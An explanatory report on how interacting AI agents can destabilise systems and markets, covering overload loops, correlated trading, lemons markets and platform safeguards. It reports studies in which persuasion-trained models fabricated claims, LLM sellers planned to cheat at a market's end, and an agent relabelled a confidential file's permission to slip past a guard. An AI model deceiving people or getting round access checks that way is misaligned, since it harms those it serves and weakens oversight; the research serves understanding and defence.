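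Recovery becomes impossible once the queue exceeds about 140 requests, the number the server can clear in four steps. Each new request then waits more than four steps, and its client sends a copy. The server now receives at least 60 items per step and can handle only 35, so the queue grows and the clients send still more copies. Many of the copies repeat requests that the server has since answered, and processing them wastes time that it needs for new ones. An operator who looked only at new requests would miss the overload, because those alone are within the server's capacity.

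Each part of this system acts on its own problem. The server works through its queue, and the clients resend requests that seem lost. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe this with a "potential", a measure of how far a component is from its goal. The potential is zero at the goal, and the component's own actions never increase it. The server's potential is the number of waiting requests beyond what it can handle in one step. An action is destabilising if it can raise another component's potential or fail to lower one that is above zero.

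A metastable fault is a loop of components in which each can destabilise the next. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that a metastable failure can't occur without such a loop. The proof assumes that each component can settle once those acting on it have settled, and that simultaneous actions have the same effect as the same actions in some order. Engineers can therefore look for these loops in advance by checking the components in pairs and then seeing whether the destabilising links form a loop.

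A feedback loop doesn't always cause a failure, because the order of events also matters. Clients can give the server time to catch up by waiting longer after each unanswered request, a method related to internet congestion control. The server can also answer new requests before repeated ones. Both remedies delay the destabilising actions until the stabilising ones have taken effect.

The same paper reports a case from a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called the cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it a regular signal, and if the signal stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke another. When several servers crashed, the rest became overloaded and failed to send their signals, so the manager put them to sleep as well. Servers took much longer to wake than to put to sleep, which left even fewer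 to share the load. When the replacements woke up, they too became overloaded and stopped sending signals. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a new manager that delays each sleep command by longer than the wake-up time plus the time it waits for a missing signal, so replacements always start before the old servers stop. They proved that this manager recovers from any temporary wave of crashes, under simplifying assumptions such as overload ending as soon as enough servers are active. Unlike the agents in the pool, the old manager had up-to-date readings. It detected the silence correctly but attributed it to the wrong cause, and the delay keeps the new manager from acting on the same mistake too soon.

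A major outage at Amazon's cloud business shows how long such a state can last. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to an out-of-date check, the same problem that overfilled the pool in the first example. A program confirmed that its plan for network addresses was newer than the one in force, but long delays meant that another program had installed an even newer plan by the time the first program applied its own. The old plan replaced the new one. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan, which left a widely used database service without an address.

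Engineers had restored the address information by 2:25 a.m., but another part of the cloud did not recover. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers needs a current lease on a machine before it can start new work on it, and many leases had expired during the outage. It tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting the lease managers, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the original fault was fixed.

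Later that morning, the health-check system for Amazon's load balancers began testing new servers before their network connections were ready. Healthy equipment alternately failed and passed the tests, so the system kept removing it from service and putting it back. Engineers eventually turned off the automatic removals. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

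*Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud company, calls these failures rare and credits existing safeguards with preventing or containing the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. The cases above involve ordinary automation, but AI agents can create the same conditions. Anthropic's agents, for example, flooded a job queue with requests, which adds load when capacity is scarce. Anthropic's figures don't show whether an overload there would have outlasted its trigger.

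### Selling at the same time

In financial markets, agents' reactions can amplify the original disturbance. If agents sell when prices fall, their sales lower prices further and may trigger more selling. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) points to October 1987, when institutions managed $60–90 billion with formulas that sold shares as prices fell. Another precedent is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes in a market with many automated traders.

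Kohli built a simulation to find out what might happen if AI agents managed the savings of millions of people. A natural worry is that the agents would all rely on a few models and so think alike. As the previous section's formula shows, a correlation of ρ between N agents' choices multiplies the variance of their total demand by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. Dividing N by this factor gives the effective number of independent decision-makers:

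N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

A thousand agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 2 independent agents (1,000/500.5). Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

To estimate ρ for AI advisers, Kohli combined three quantities. The first is h, the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's circumstances, which Kohli set at 0.4. The second is the agreement between models from different companies, a, which is 0.48. The third is market concentration, H, the sum of the squared market shares. It was 0.66 in September 2026, when one company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. The average correlation is then

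(1 − h)[a + (1 − a)H] = 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49,

so the whole population of advisers counts as about two independent investors. Even an unlimited number of equally popular providers would raise this only to about 3.5, because models from different companies still tend to agree.

Yet this similarity of views did not cause the market-wide losses in the simulation. Kohli's agents traded 20 large US shares, with underlying returns from real data for 1990–2022. Each agent formed a view, chose a portfolio, applied automatic risk rules and traded at once. Half of the agents cut their shareholdings when recent volatility rose, and 30% halved theirs when a client's portfolio had fallen 15% from its peak. In the worst 1% of cases, the agents' own trading pushed the index down over five days by at least 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they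 managed 15%. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones made no measurable difference to these losses.

Views had little effect on the index because agents mostly bought shares in the companies they preferred by selling others, so even a popular opinion caused little net selling. The risk rules reduce holdings of everything, and they act together because every agent calculates volatility from the same prices with the same method. The AI agents caused about 1.5 to 1.9 times as much of this extreme selling as a traditional automated adviser that had identical views but reviewed its clients monthly on staggered dates. Those ratios have a wide margin of error because there were only three runs per setting.

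The result depends on what kind of opinion the agents share. In a separate test, Kohli made all the agents using one provider too pessimistic for five days. The index fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, but by 0.19% when it served 10%. So model concentration does matter when a popular model is wrong about the market as a whole. Concentration also makes agents crowd into the same individual shares.

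How much of the selling came from agents reacting to one another? Kohli describes the feedback with a loop gain κ. If each 1% fall in prices triggers enough selling to cause a further fall of κ%, an initial fall grows by a factor of

1 + κ + κ² + … = 1/(1 − κ).

The total fall is twice the initial fall when κ is 0.5, 20 times when κ is 0.95, and unlimited once κ reaches 1. As in the pool, 1 is the critical value for the agents' combined response, though here no delay is needed. But in the simulation, κ was estimated at only 0.06 even when every agent used the risk rules and prices moved in proportion to sales. That would make a fall about 6% larger. Including κ in a warning index also did not improve Kohli's forecasts of extreme selling. In this model, then, the losses come mainly from many agents responding to the same signal at the same time, rather than from each sale triggering the next.

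Spirals were still possible under harsher assumptions. In one variation, other traders withdrew from the market more sharply during turmoil, so each sale moved prices further, and one of three simulated economies collapsed.

Kohli tested several remedies with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Change | Effect on extreme agent-driven falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No measurable change |
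| Strong random noise in each agent's views | 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Limit on agents' share of trading | 35% smaller |
| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

The trading limit took effect when agents' trades passed 20% of daily market volume and then held them to 10%. It restricted trading on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% of days when combined with the other two measures. The combination had no measurable cost to clients and kept all three economies from collapsing in the harsher variation.

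The best measure depends on the risk rule. When all the agents had volatility rules, varying their settings cut extreme falls by 65%, while slower trading cut them by 19%. When all of them had loss rules, slower trading cut extreme falls by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested that slower trading would work better for volatility rules and varied settings for loss rules. It covered only agents' reactions to price movements they had caused themselves, but most of the volatility that triggered their sales came from the market. Agents that trade more slowly still detect that volatility, but varying their settings keeps them from all selling at the same level of it.

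An operator who watched only average volatility could easily miss the danger. Volatility was 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. The damage was concentrated in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the fall from peak to trough was 8.6 percentage points deeper. With the three measures in place, the extra fall was 2.5 points, though this figure varied widely between runs. In a replay of 2008, a slower decline, the agents sold early and began buying again before the bottom, and the final low was no deeper.

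All these figures come from a calibrated simulation, because AI advisers don't yet trade on a large enough scale to measure the effects directly. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and do not run language models. The model also leaves out professional traders who might spot the agents' selling in advance and could either soften a fall by buying or deepen it by selling first. In the simulation, the combined remedy cut extreme falls by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. These varied factors such as how strongly sales move prices and how quickly the market recovers, but all kept the same basic design, in which agents move money between shares according to their views and sell everything under their risk rules.

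## How does competition between agents wear down markets and trust?

The investment agents in Kohli's simulation damaged a market without deceiving anyone. A market can also fail because sellers know more than buyers about the goods. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 with the example of used cars, where a bad car is called a "lemon".

Suppose buyers value an honest item at 100 and a dishonest one at 20, but can't tell them apart before paying. If a share q of the items is honest, the average item is worth

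100q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 80q,

and buyers will pay no more than that. Honest sellers need at least 70 to cover their costs, so they stay only if 20 + 80q is at least 70, which means that q must be at least 62.5%. Below that share the honest sellers leave, only dishonest items remain, and the price falls to 20.

A market with 70 honest and 30 dishonest sellers, each offering one item, is above the threshold, and the price is 76. If somebody then opens 13 more dishonest accounts, the honest share drops to 61.9% and the price to 69.6, so all 70 honest sellers leave. Each of their sales had created 30 units of value, the item's worth to the buyer minus its cost to the seller. The dishonest sellers lose too, because the price then falls to 20. But one extra dishonest account lowers the price by only about half a unit, and everyone else bears most of that cost, as with the extra driver on Pigou's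 short road. Staying above the threshold depends on the whole market, so no seller can ensure it alone.

If honest sellers have different costs, a market can unravel even when it starts with a higher share of honest sellers. Suppose 40 honest sellers need a price of at least 70, another 40 need at least 85, and 25 sellers are dishonest. The market is 76% honest, but the price is only 81, so the sellers who need 85 leave. The honest share then falls to 61.5% and the price to 69, so the remaining honest sellers leave too.

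AI agents already advertise their services in a way that can undermine trust. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) points out that the common protocols for hiring other agents let an agent list its skills but not how often it performs them correctly, so a reliable agent and an unreliable one can publish the same listing. A listing can mislead without deliberate deception, because language models are poor judges of their own competence. An agent's owner can also switch it to a cheaper model without changing the listing. Errors compound when agents pass work along. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time and the result depends on all three, it is right about 61% of the time. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how much dishonesty competition produces.

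### Rewarding whatever persuades

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a language model to win over an audience also makes it less truthful. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, said which one they preferred and why. In one training method, the model learned to imitate the message that the majority preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared each trained model with the original on 1,024 new items per task. With the second method, the results were as follows:

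| Task | Model | Trained model's win rate against the original | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

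Some changes were small but could matter. One trained model made up the claim that a watch case was silicone, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also became more common, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen. These changes occurred even though the models were prompted to stay truthful.

The best-known figures from this work make the trade-off look neater than it was, because some of the results paired in the abstract come from different training methods or models. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deception by 5.7%. Its election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Its social media figures do belong together. Qwen gained 7.5 points there, and its disinformation rose by 188.6%, from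 1.7% to 4.8% of posts.

GPT-4o compared each message with its source material and flagged problems. Human reviewers checked 100 examples and agreed with it on 88. For each type of problem, they checked only ten examples without it, which is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent. Most of the rates in the table are only a few percent, so the changes are more informative than the levels. El and Zou repeated each measurement three times. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much larger than the variation between repeats, but the rise in Llama's misleading sales pitches is not. In two of the three repeats, GPT-4o flagged 26 of 1,024 pitches both before and after training.

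El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar traits instead of short biographies. The trained models again won more often. On average, misleading sales pitches rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The trained Llama model's product descriptions were also more persuasive to real people, who preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result.

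It is less clear that competition between sellers caused the deception. The two messages in each training comparison came from the same model, and no seller reacted to a rival. The experiment shows what happens when an audience's approval decides which behaviour survives, but it did not test a race between sellers. The simulated audience, like the buyers in Akerlof's market, also couldn't penalise a false claim, because it saw only the messages and not the source material. Real customers can sometimes check, and El and Zou acknowledge that this might reduce the effect.

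A later experiment with a different design found a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical London court cases and rewarded them only for making a simulated juror more confident of guilt. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented facts easier to identify than in a sales pitch. When the juror began at 10% confidence, training increased the average shift in confidence from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger one. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

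Honest techniques such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not depend on whether the persuasion was honest. The models also did not always recognise their own fabrications. Even after Wei and colleagues trained them to recognise these almost perfectly, they used dishonest or coercive tactics about as often as before.

Penalising such tactics during training worked better, reducing them by more than half, but the average shift in belief improved by only about a quarter. Some of that reduction may not be real, because the same model played the juror, identified the misconduct that the penalty was based on, and graded the final results. A prosecutor could have learned to write in ways that model would miss.

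A seller who adopts such a penalty alone loses some persuasive power relative to rivals who don't. Neither experiment tests how sellers would respond to that disadvantage.

### Five firms and the cheapest price

Sellers can also ruin one another without deceiving anybody. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a price war between five firms, each run by a language model, that sold the same product for 365 days. Each firm started with 500 units of cash, paid 1 unit for each item it stocked and 2 units a day in overheads, and closed permanently if its cash fell below zero. About 30 customers arrived each day, and each compared prices at a few randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest.

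When customers compared three prices, the bankruptcy rate was 0.87 for firms run by Gemini 3 Flash, 0.67 for GPT 5.4 and 0.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The market was the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the models' pricing strategies. The average final price was 1.9 times the cost of an item with Sonnet, but 3.4 times with Gemini and 3.7 times with GPT, because the few surviving firms could charge what they liked.

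Each rate comes from only three runs with 15 firms in total, and the bankruptcy counts were 13, 10 and 0. The gap between Gemini and Sonnet is too wide to dismiss as chance, since every Gemini market lost at least three firms and no Sonnet market lost any. Gemini and GPT differ by only three firms.

Karten and colleagues then gave some firms a "stabilizing" prompt. It told them never to sell below cost including overheads, not to follow competitors' price cuts, and to buy stock cautiously. It also showed them their own most successful past decisions. The effect depended on how many prices customers compared:

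- When customers saw one price, three stabilizing firms out of five were enough to bring bankruptcy down to between 13% and 20%.
- When customers saw three prices, bankruptcy among Gemini firms stayed above 80% with three stabilizing firms and fell to 7% only when all five had the prompt. For GPT, three stabilizing firms also left the rate above 80%, which is higher than with none.
- When customers saw all five prices, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five had the prompt.

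Showing buyers more prices therefore made collapse more likely. Karten and colleagues attribute this to firms undercutting one another more aggressively, until they sold below cost. But that can't fully explain the last result if the firms obeyed a prompt that forbade selling below cost.

The way customers chose probably contributed. If the five firms charge different prices and none runs out of stock, their expected shares of sales are as follows:

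| Prices each customer sees | Cheapest firm | Second | Third | Fourth | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A firm can charge a sensible price and still go bankrupt because a rival charges slightly less. It also has little time to adjust, because the profit formula deducts a tax of 5% of its cash every day. A firm that sells nothing therefore closes after 51 days, whereas with overheads alone it would last about 250. Real customers also choose shops for reasons such as location or loyalty, which keeps more expensive firms in business for longer.

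Since prompts failed in the harder markets, Karten and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, by rewarding it for profits and a healthy market. As the model improved, they made the task harder by reducing the number of firms that followed the stabilizing strategy. During training, the share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%. Untrained competitors also benefited, with their survival rate rising from 0% to 68%. The trained model ranked first among 20 models on a combined score for market health, though similar measures had guided its training.

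These training markets lasted only 32 days and the competitors were fixed copies of the original model, so it is unclear whether the improvement would last for a year or survive rivals that learn to exploit a firm that won't cut its prices. Customers also pay for the stability, since prices settled at about twice the cost of an item, while a firm with a fifth of the customers could break even at about 1.33 times that cost.

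### Used cars and fake sellers

In Agent Bazaar's other market, quality was again hidden from buyers. Twelve seller accounts offered used cars to twelve buyers for 50 rounds. One dishonest operator secretly ran several of the seller accounts, known as Sybil identities. These sold only poor cars, worth 5,000 each, but advertised them as better ones in varied writing styles.

Buyers could see a seller's reputation, the share of positive votes among the last ten. When a Sybil account's reputation fell below 30%, the operator replaced it with a new account that started at 80%.

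With three Sybil accounts, the operator earned less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, the share rose to between 10% and 17%, depending on which model did the buying. Over the same change, bids fell from about ten per round to six.

This looks like Akerlof's mechanism, but the experiment's design allows another explanation. There were always twelve sellers, so going from three Sybil accounts to nine also cut the number of honest sellers from nine to three. Buyers would have found fewer good cars even if they had trusted sellers as much as before. And because the researchers set the number of honest sellers, the experiment can't show whether such sellers would leave. Buyers also largely avoided the fraudulent accounts, which took at most 17% of the revenue even though they made up three quarters of all accounts.

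Honest sellers had nearly perfect reputation scores, while those of Sybil accounts fell to between 40% and 50%, but ordinary buyers did not use the difference consistently. Karten and colleagues gave buyers a "skeptical" prompt with typical prices for each level of quality, a warning that some sellers misdescribe their cars, and an instruction to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and the buyer's own past purchases. With six Sybil accounts and Gemini buyers, the prompt cut the operator's share of revenue by about 30% without reducing trade much. Buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

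Training the 9B model as a buyer raised its Sybil detection rate from 88% to 92%, and its rate of purchases from Sybil sellers was 11%. Its rate of honest purchases was also low, between 17% and 33%. These figures are hard to interpret because a buyer sees up to five cars and can buy only one. If the rates count individual listings, a buyer that picks one of five at random already avoids 80% of the fraudulent ones, and a buyer that never buys avoids all of them.

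Sellers in Agent Bazaar's used-car market were dishonest because the researchers told them to be. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let GPT-4o sellers in another simulated market choose whether to misrepresent their goods. The platform fixed prices so that a seller made a profit of 4 on a high-quality item sold honestly and 6 on a low-quality item sold as high-quality.

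When only buyers' ratings restrained them, sellers made an average of 45.8 counterfeit sales out of 357, or about 13%. They were honest in most sales even though lying earned more in the short run. But when the researchers asked about their plans, every seller said it intended to take advantage of the market's end, when bad ratings would no longer matter.

Lei and colleagues then let sellers back their claims with a deposit, which they lost if a buyer proved a claim false. Counterfeit sales fell to 14 out of 462, or 3%, while total trade and sellers' profits rose.

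Deposits worked less well when sellers received messages about a price war. These sellers averaged 8.0 counterfeit sales with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between the five runs. Lei and colleagues suggest that thinner margins make honesty relatively less attractive. But the messages did not increase cheating overall. With ratings alone, sellers who received them made far fewer counterfeit sales than those in the original test. Sellers in the price-war test could also communicate with one another, unlike the original sellers, so comparing the two tests doesn't isolate the effect of pressure.

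### Whom to believe

If deception is a risk, it may seem safest to make every agent more sceptical. Two of Anthropic's experiments show why this can backfire.

The first tested whether an agent notices that a source is lying. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scripted "scouts", one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not warned, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better, though the test covered only Anthropic's own models.

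The second experiment tested the opposite skill. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but individual members also held private facts that should have changed the decision. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. Guessing at random would have been right half the time, so discussion mostly led the weaker groups to agree on the wrong answer. Members either did not share what only they knew or stopped pressing their point once the others agreed. They could reason well enough, since a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

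An agent in the first experiment should discount the source that contradicts the others, but in the second it should listen to the member who does. Suppose the shared facts make option A 80% likely to be right, and one member reports a fact that would settle the matter in favour of B. If the listener thinks the report is true with probability t, and otherwise learns nothing from it, the probability that B is right is

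t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.8t.

The listener should choose B if t is above 37.5%. A listener that assigns the same t to everyone will therefore follow every such report, including the liar's, if t is above that threshold. If it lowers t below the threshold to avoid following the liar, it will also ignore the colleague.

The listener has to judge each source separately, for instance by its track record or by whether its reports agree with facts that others can check. Anthropic notes that human institutions already do this. Courts give less weight to testimony from people with something to gain, but they also protect a lone witness. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so an agent can improve at one skill without getting worse at the other.

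### More papers than reviewers can read

Academic publishing shows how a system can come under strain when a signal of quality becomes easy to produce. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that reviewers used to treat a long, polished paper as a sign of careful research because it took so much effort to write. AI can now produce competent academic prose on demand, so polish no longer separates good papers from bad. Reviewers have to examine the research itself, which takes much longer, just as more papers are arriving. Each author gains from submitting another paper, while reviewers do most of the extra work.

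The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 in response. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and predicts 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or more without new limits. STOC's public submission list contains 1,665 papers. The programme committee has 99 members, so that is about 17 papers per member, compared with 8 for 800 submissions, and each paper needs several readers. Other conferences report similar growth. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

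The committee's concern goes beyond weak papers. AI tools can help people make progress on important problems, or even solve them, without understanding the problem or why it matters. Such a paper may be correct, but its authors may be unable to answer questions about it at the conference. The call for papers from STOC sets out the main changes:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
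- Submissions are public and name their authors, who must be human and take responsibility for the work.
- Authors must provide a video of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the paper.
- Authors may use AI but must disclose substantive use. Reviewers may also use it, with the authors' consent.

The five-paper limit directly restricts volume, and making names public puts authors' reputations at stake. The video is meant to be easy for authors who understand their work and hard for others, though an author could read out an AI-written script.

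The committee describes the rules as experiments. Submissions exceeded its forecast even with the limit in place, but the limit affects only the most prolific authors. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. We also can't tell from the count whether average quality fell, since some of the growth may be good research that AI made possible. Authors will learn the committee's decisions on 1 February 2027.

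## Which system-wide conditions could be written down?

STOC's limit of five papers per author is easy to check, but it restricts individuals and leaves the total open. An operator who wants to protect a whole platform needs conditions on the platform itself. Overload, oscillation, crowding, false records and ruined markets call for different conditions, which fall into five families:

| Family | Condition | Data needed | A failure it would stop | A failure it would miss |
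|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Total use plus reservations ≤ C | Every agent's use and reservations | Two agents claim the same free space | Half the capacity stands idle |
| Pace | Combined gain ≤ K, change per step ≤ R, or time between changes ≥ D | Times and sizes of changes, or how strongly agents respond | Agents overcorrect because readings are late | A price settles at a harmful level |
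| Dispersion | nₐ/N ≤ s for every move a | Time and type of every agent's moves | Investment agents all sell at once | Differences between agents disrupt traffic |
| Integrity | Every change to a record matches an authorised transaction | A full log and a list of permissions | An agent overwrites the shared meter | Accurate records show that orders never arrived |
| Outcome floors | Welfare ≥ W, concentration ≤ H, deception rate ≤ δ | Prices, costs, market shares and audits | Fraud takes over a market | A crash ends before anyone measures it |

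In the dispersion condition, nₐ is the number of agents that make move a in one interval, N is the number of active agents, and s is the largest share the operator allows. The operator also chooses the other limits.

### Capacity and pace

The capacity condition applies to money as well as machines. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a shared budget of $100,000 that two agents can exceed by spending at the same moment, just as two agents overfilled the pool. It suggests a supervising agent that sees the global state and rules on every proposal.

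Limiting each agent's requests does not necessarily keep the total within capacity. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) had four agents share 100 units of computing capacity and capped each request at 30. Four capped requests can still total 120, so the platform had to scale requests down when they exceeded 100. Showing agents the cap also led some to request more than they needed. Among agents that needed less than 30, requests for exactly 30 rose from 0 to 7 out of 256 when agents pursued their own payoff, and from 2 to 16 when they pursued everyone's. Telling agents to request only what the task needed brought both numbers to 0.

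Conditions on the pace of change matter most when readings arrive late. An operator can check dwell times and rate limits from a record of changes alone, but would have to estimate the agents' combined gain from how the agents react to disturbances.

Germany has tried something like a dwell time for fuel prices. Since 1 April 2026, according to mobiFlip's *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026), petrol stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports that in the government's first evaluation, prices changed only six or seven times a day and were steadier, but fuel apparently got no cheaper. ADAC, a motoring association, wants to abolish the rule, and ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reports that the question has reached the Bundesrat, which represents the states.

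The disappointment is about price levels, which a dwell time doesn't control. The rule also forces stations that raise prices to do so at the same moment, so a condition that slows each participant down can make the whole population move together.

### Dispersion

Random delays are a simple way to spread out moves. Britain's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require car chargers to be able to delay charging by a random time of up to 1,800 seconds, with a default maximum of 600. If 10,000 cars are due to start charging at 10 p.m. and their delays are spread evenly over 600 seconds, about 1,000 start each minute. The delay makes demand rise more gradually, but all 10,000 cars are charging by 10:10, so the grid still needs a capacity condition.

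How much randomness is enough depends on how many agents think alike. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, studied a game in which agents choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Suppose ordinary agents favour one side with probability 1/2 + ε, while agents with a better model detect this and choose the other side with probability q. In a large population, the better model stops being an advantage when its share of agents reaches

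f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, this is 25%. Above that share, the agents with the better model crowd the side they expected to be empty and do worse than the others. If each of these agents makes half of its choices by coin flip, the threshold rises to 40%, but the same reversal happens above it. Because a fixed amount of randomness only raises the threshold, a platform needs to measure the share of agents making the same move and spread them out more as that share grows.

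It may also have to supply the randomness itself, as a charger's timer does whether or not the driver pays attention to it. In a pilot with 11 agents, Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number, but few of their choices followed it, and the better model's advantage did not return.

Limiting each AI company's share of the agents isn't a reliable substitute for measuring what the agents do. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models in 64 trading scenarios, using the part of their trading that the gap between price and true value did not explain. This part was more similar in pairs of more capable models, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they provide weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would.

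Agreement among agents can also be useful. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues found that prices stayed closer to the true value as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every agent read commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. A dispersion ceiling would slow both the useful and the harmful reactions, because it limits how many agents move together regardless of whether they are right.

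*Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that small differences between AI drivers can destabilise a whole line of traffic when the cars' safety braking amplifies them. A dispersion condition would not prevent this, because the instability can arise without the drivers making the same move.

### Records and authorised changes

A detailed scheme for protecting the integrity of business records dates from 1987. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computer security had concentrated on secrecy, a military priority, and neglected the accurate records that businesses need. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their proposal as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. In more detail, the scheme works like this:

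1. Verification procedures check that the protected records are valid, for example that customers' balances add up to the money in the bank.
2. Only certified transactions may change those records. Certifying a transaction means establishing that it always takes valid records to valid records.
3. A list states which user may run which transaction on which records. Whoever certifies a transaction may not run it.
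4. Every transaction adds enough detail to an append-only log for an auditor to reconstruct what happened.
5. Information from outside enters through a transaction that either turns it into a valid record or rejects it.

The first two steps match the two tests for an inductive invariant. The verification procedure confirms that the records are valid at the start, and certification confirms that every permitted step keeps them valid. For example, when a buyer pays 40, a single transaction must subtract 40 from the buyer's balance, add 40 to the platform's holding account and mark the order as paid. If it did only one of these, the books would no longer balance.

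Books can balance even when they include a delivery that never happened. Separation of duties guards against this by requiring different people to place an order, confirm its arrival and release the payment, so that a fraudster needs accomplices. On a platform for agents, one owner could use several accounts (Sybil identities) to fill all three roles, so the condition has to require a different verified owner for each role.

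*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) applies the principle to AI agents with powerful permissions. It cites a security standard that requires ordinary software, never the model, to enforce access decisions.

The software also has to check the right information. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, an agent handled a confidential file that its organisation did not let outsiders receive without approval. Sending the file to an outside specialist earned the agent a higher reward than most of the permitted alternatives. In some scenarios, the agent could change the file's visible permission to "allowed" by relabelling it, although nobody had lifted the restriction. A guard that checked the visible permission let violations through in 22 of 96 episodes, while one that traced permission back to the original decision let none through.

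Abdullah X built this loophole deliberately, and one model, DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 18 of the 22 violations, so the rate may be very different elsewhere. The stricter guard blocked at least one action in 51 of the main study's 384 episodes, and in 44 of those the agent still finished the task in a permitted way.

### Why trust can't be a strict invariant

A platform controls its records, but trust consists of the expectations of people and agents, which can change when nothing on the platform does. News of a fraud elsewhere may scare buyers away overnight, and an owner may switch an agent to a model that is more willing or less willing to rely on strangers. No list of permitted platform actions covers these events, so no proof can guarantee that trust survives them.

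An operator can set limits only on measurable proxies, such as the share of orders that buyers dispute, the accuracy of ratings, or the share of accounts with a verified owner. These proxies can become unreliable once sellers or the platform try to improve them.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 orders go wrong and 60% of the affected buyers complain, giving a dispute rate of 6%. A seller could get below a 5% limit by cutting failed orders to 80, which would lower the rate to 4.8%. But it could also make complaining so tedious that only 40% of affected buyers do it. The rate would then fall to 4%, even though just as many orders fail and buyers have more reason to leave.

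A rule that every active seller must have a reputation of at least 30% would also have failed against the dishonest operator in Agent Bazaar, which replaced any account that fell below that level. The rule would have appeared to work while the fraud continued.

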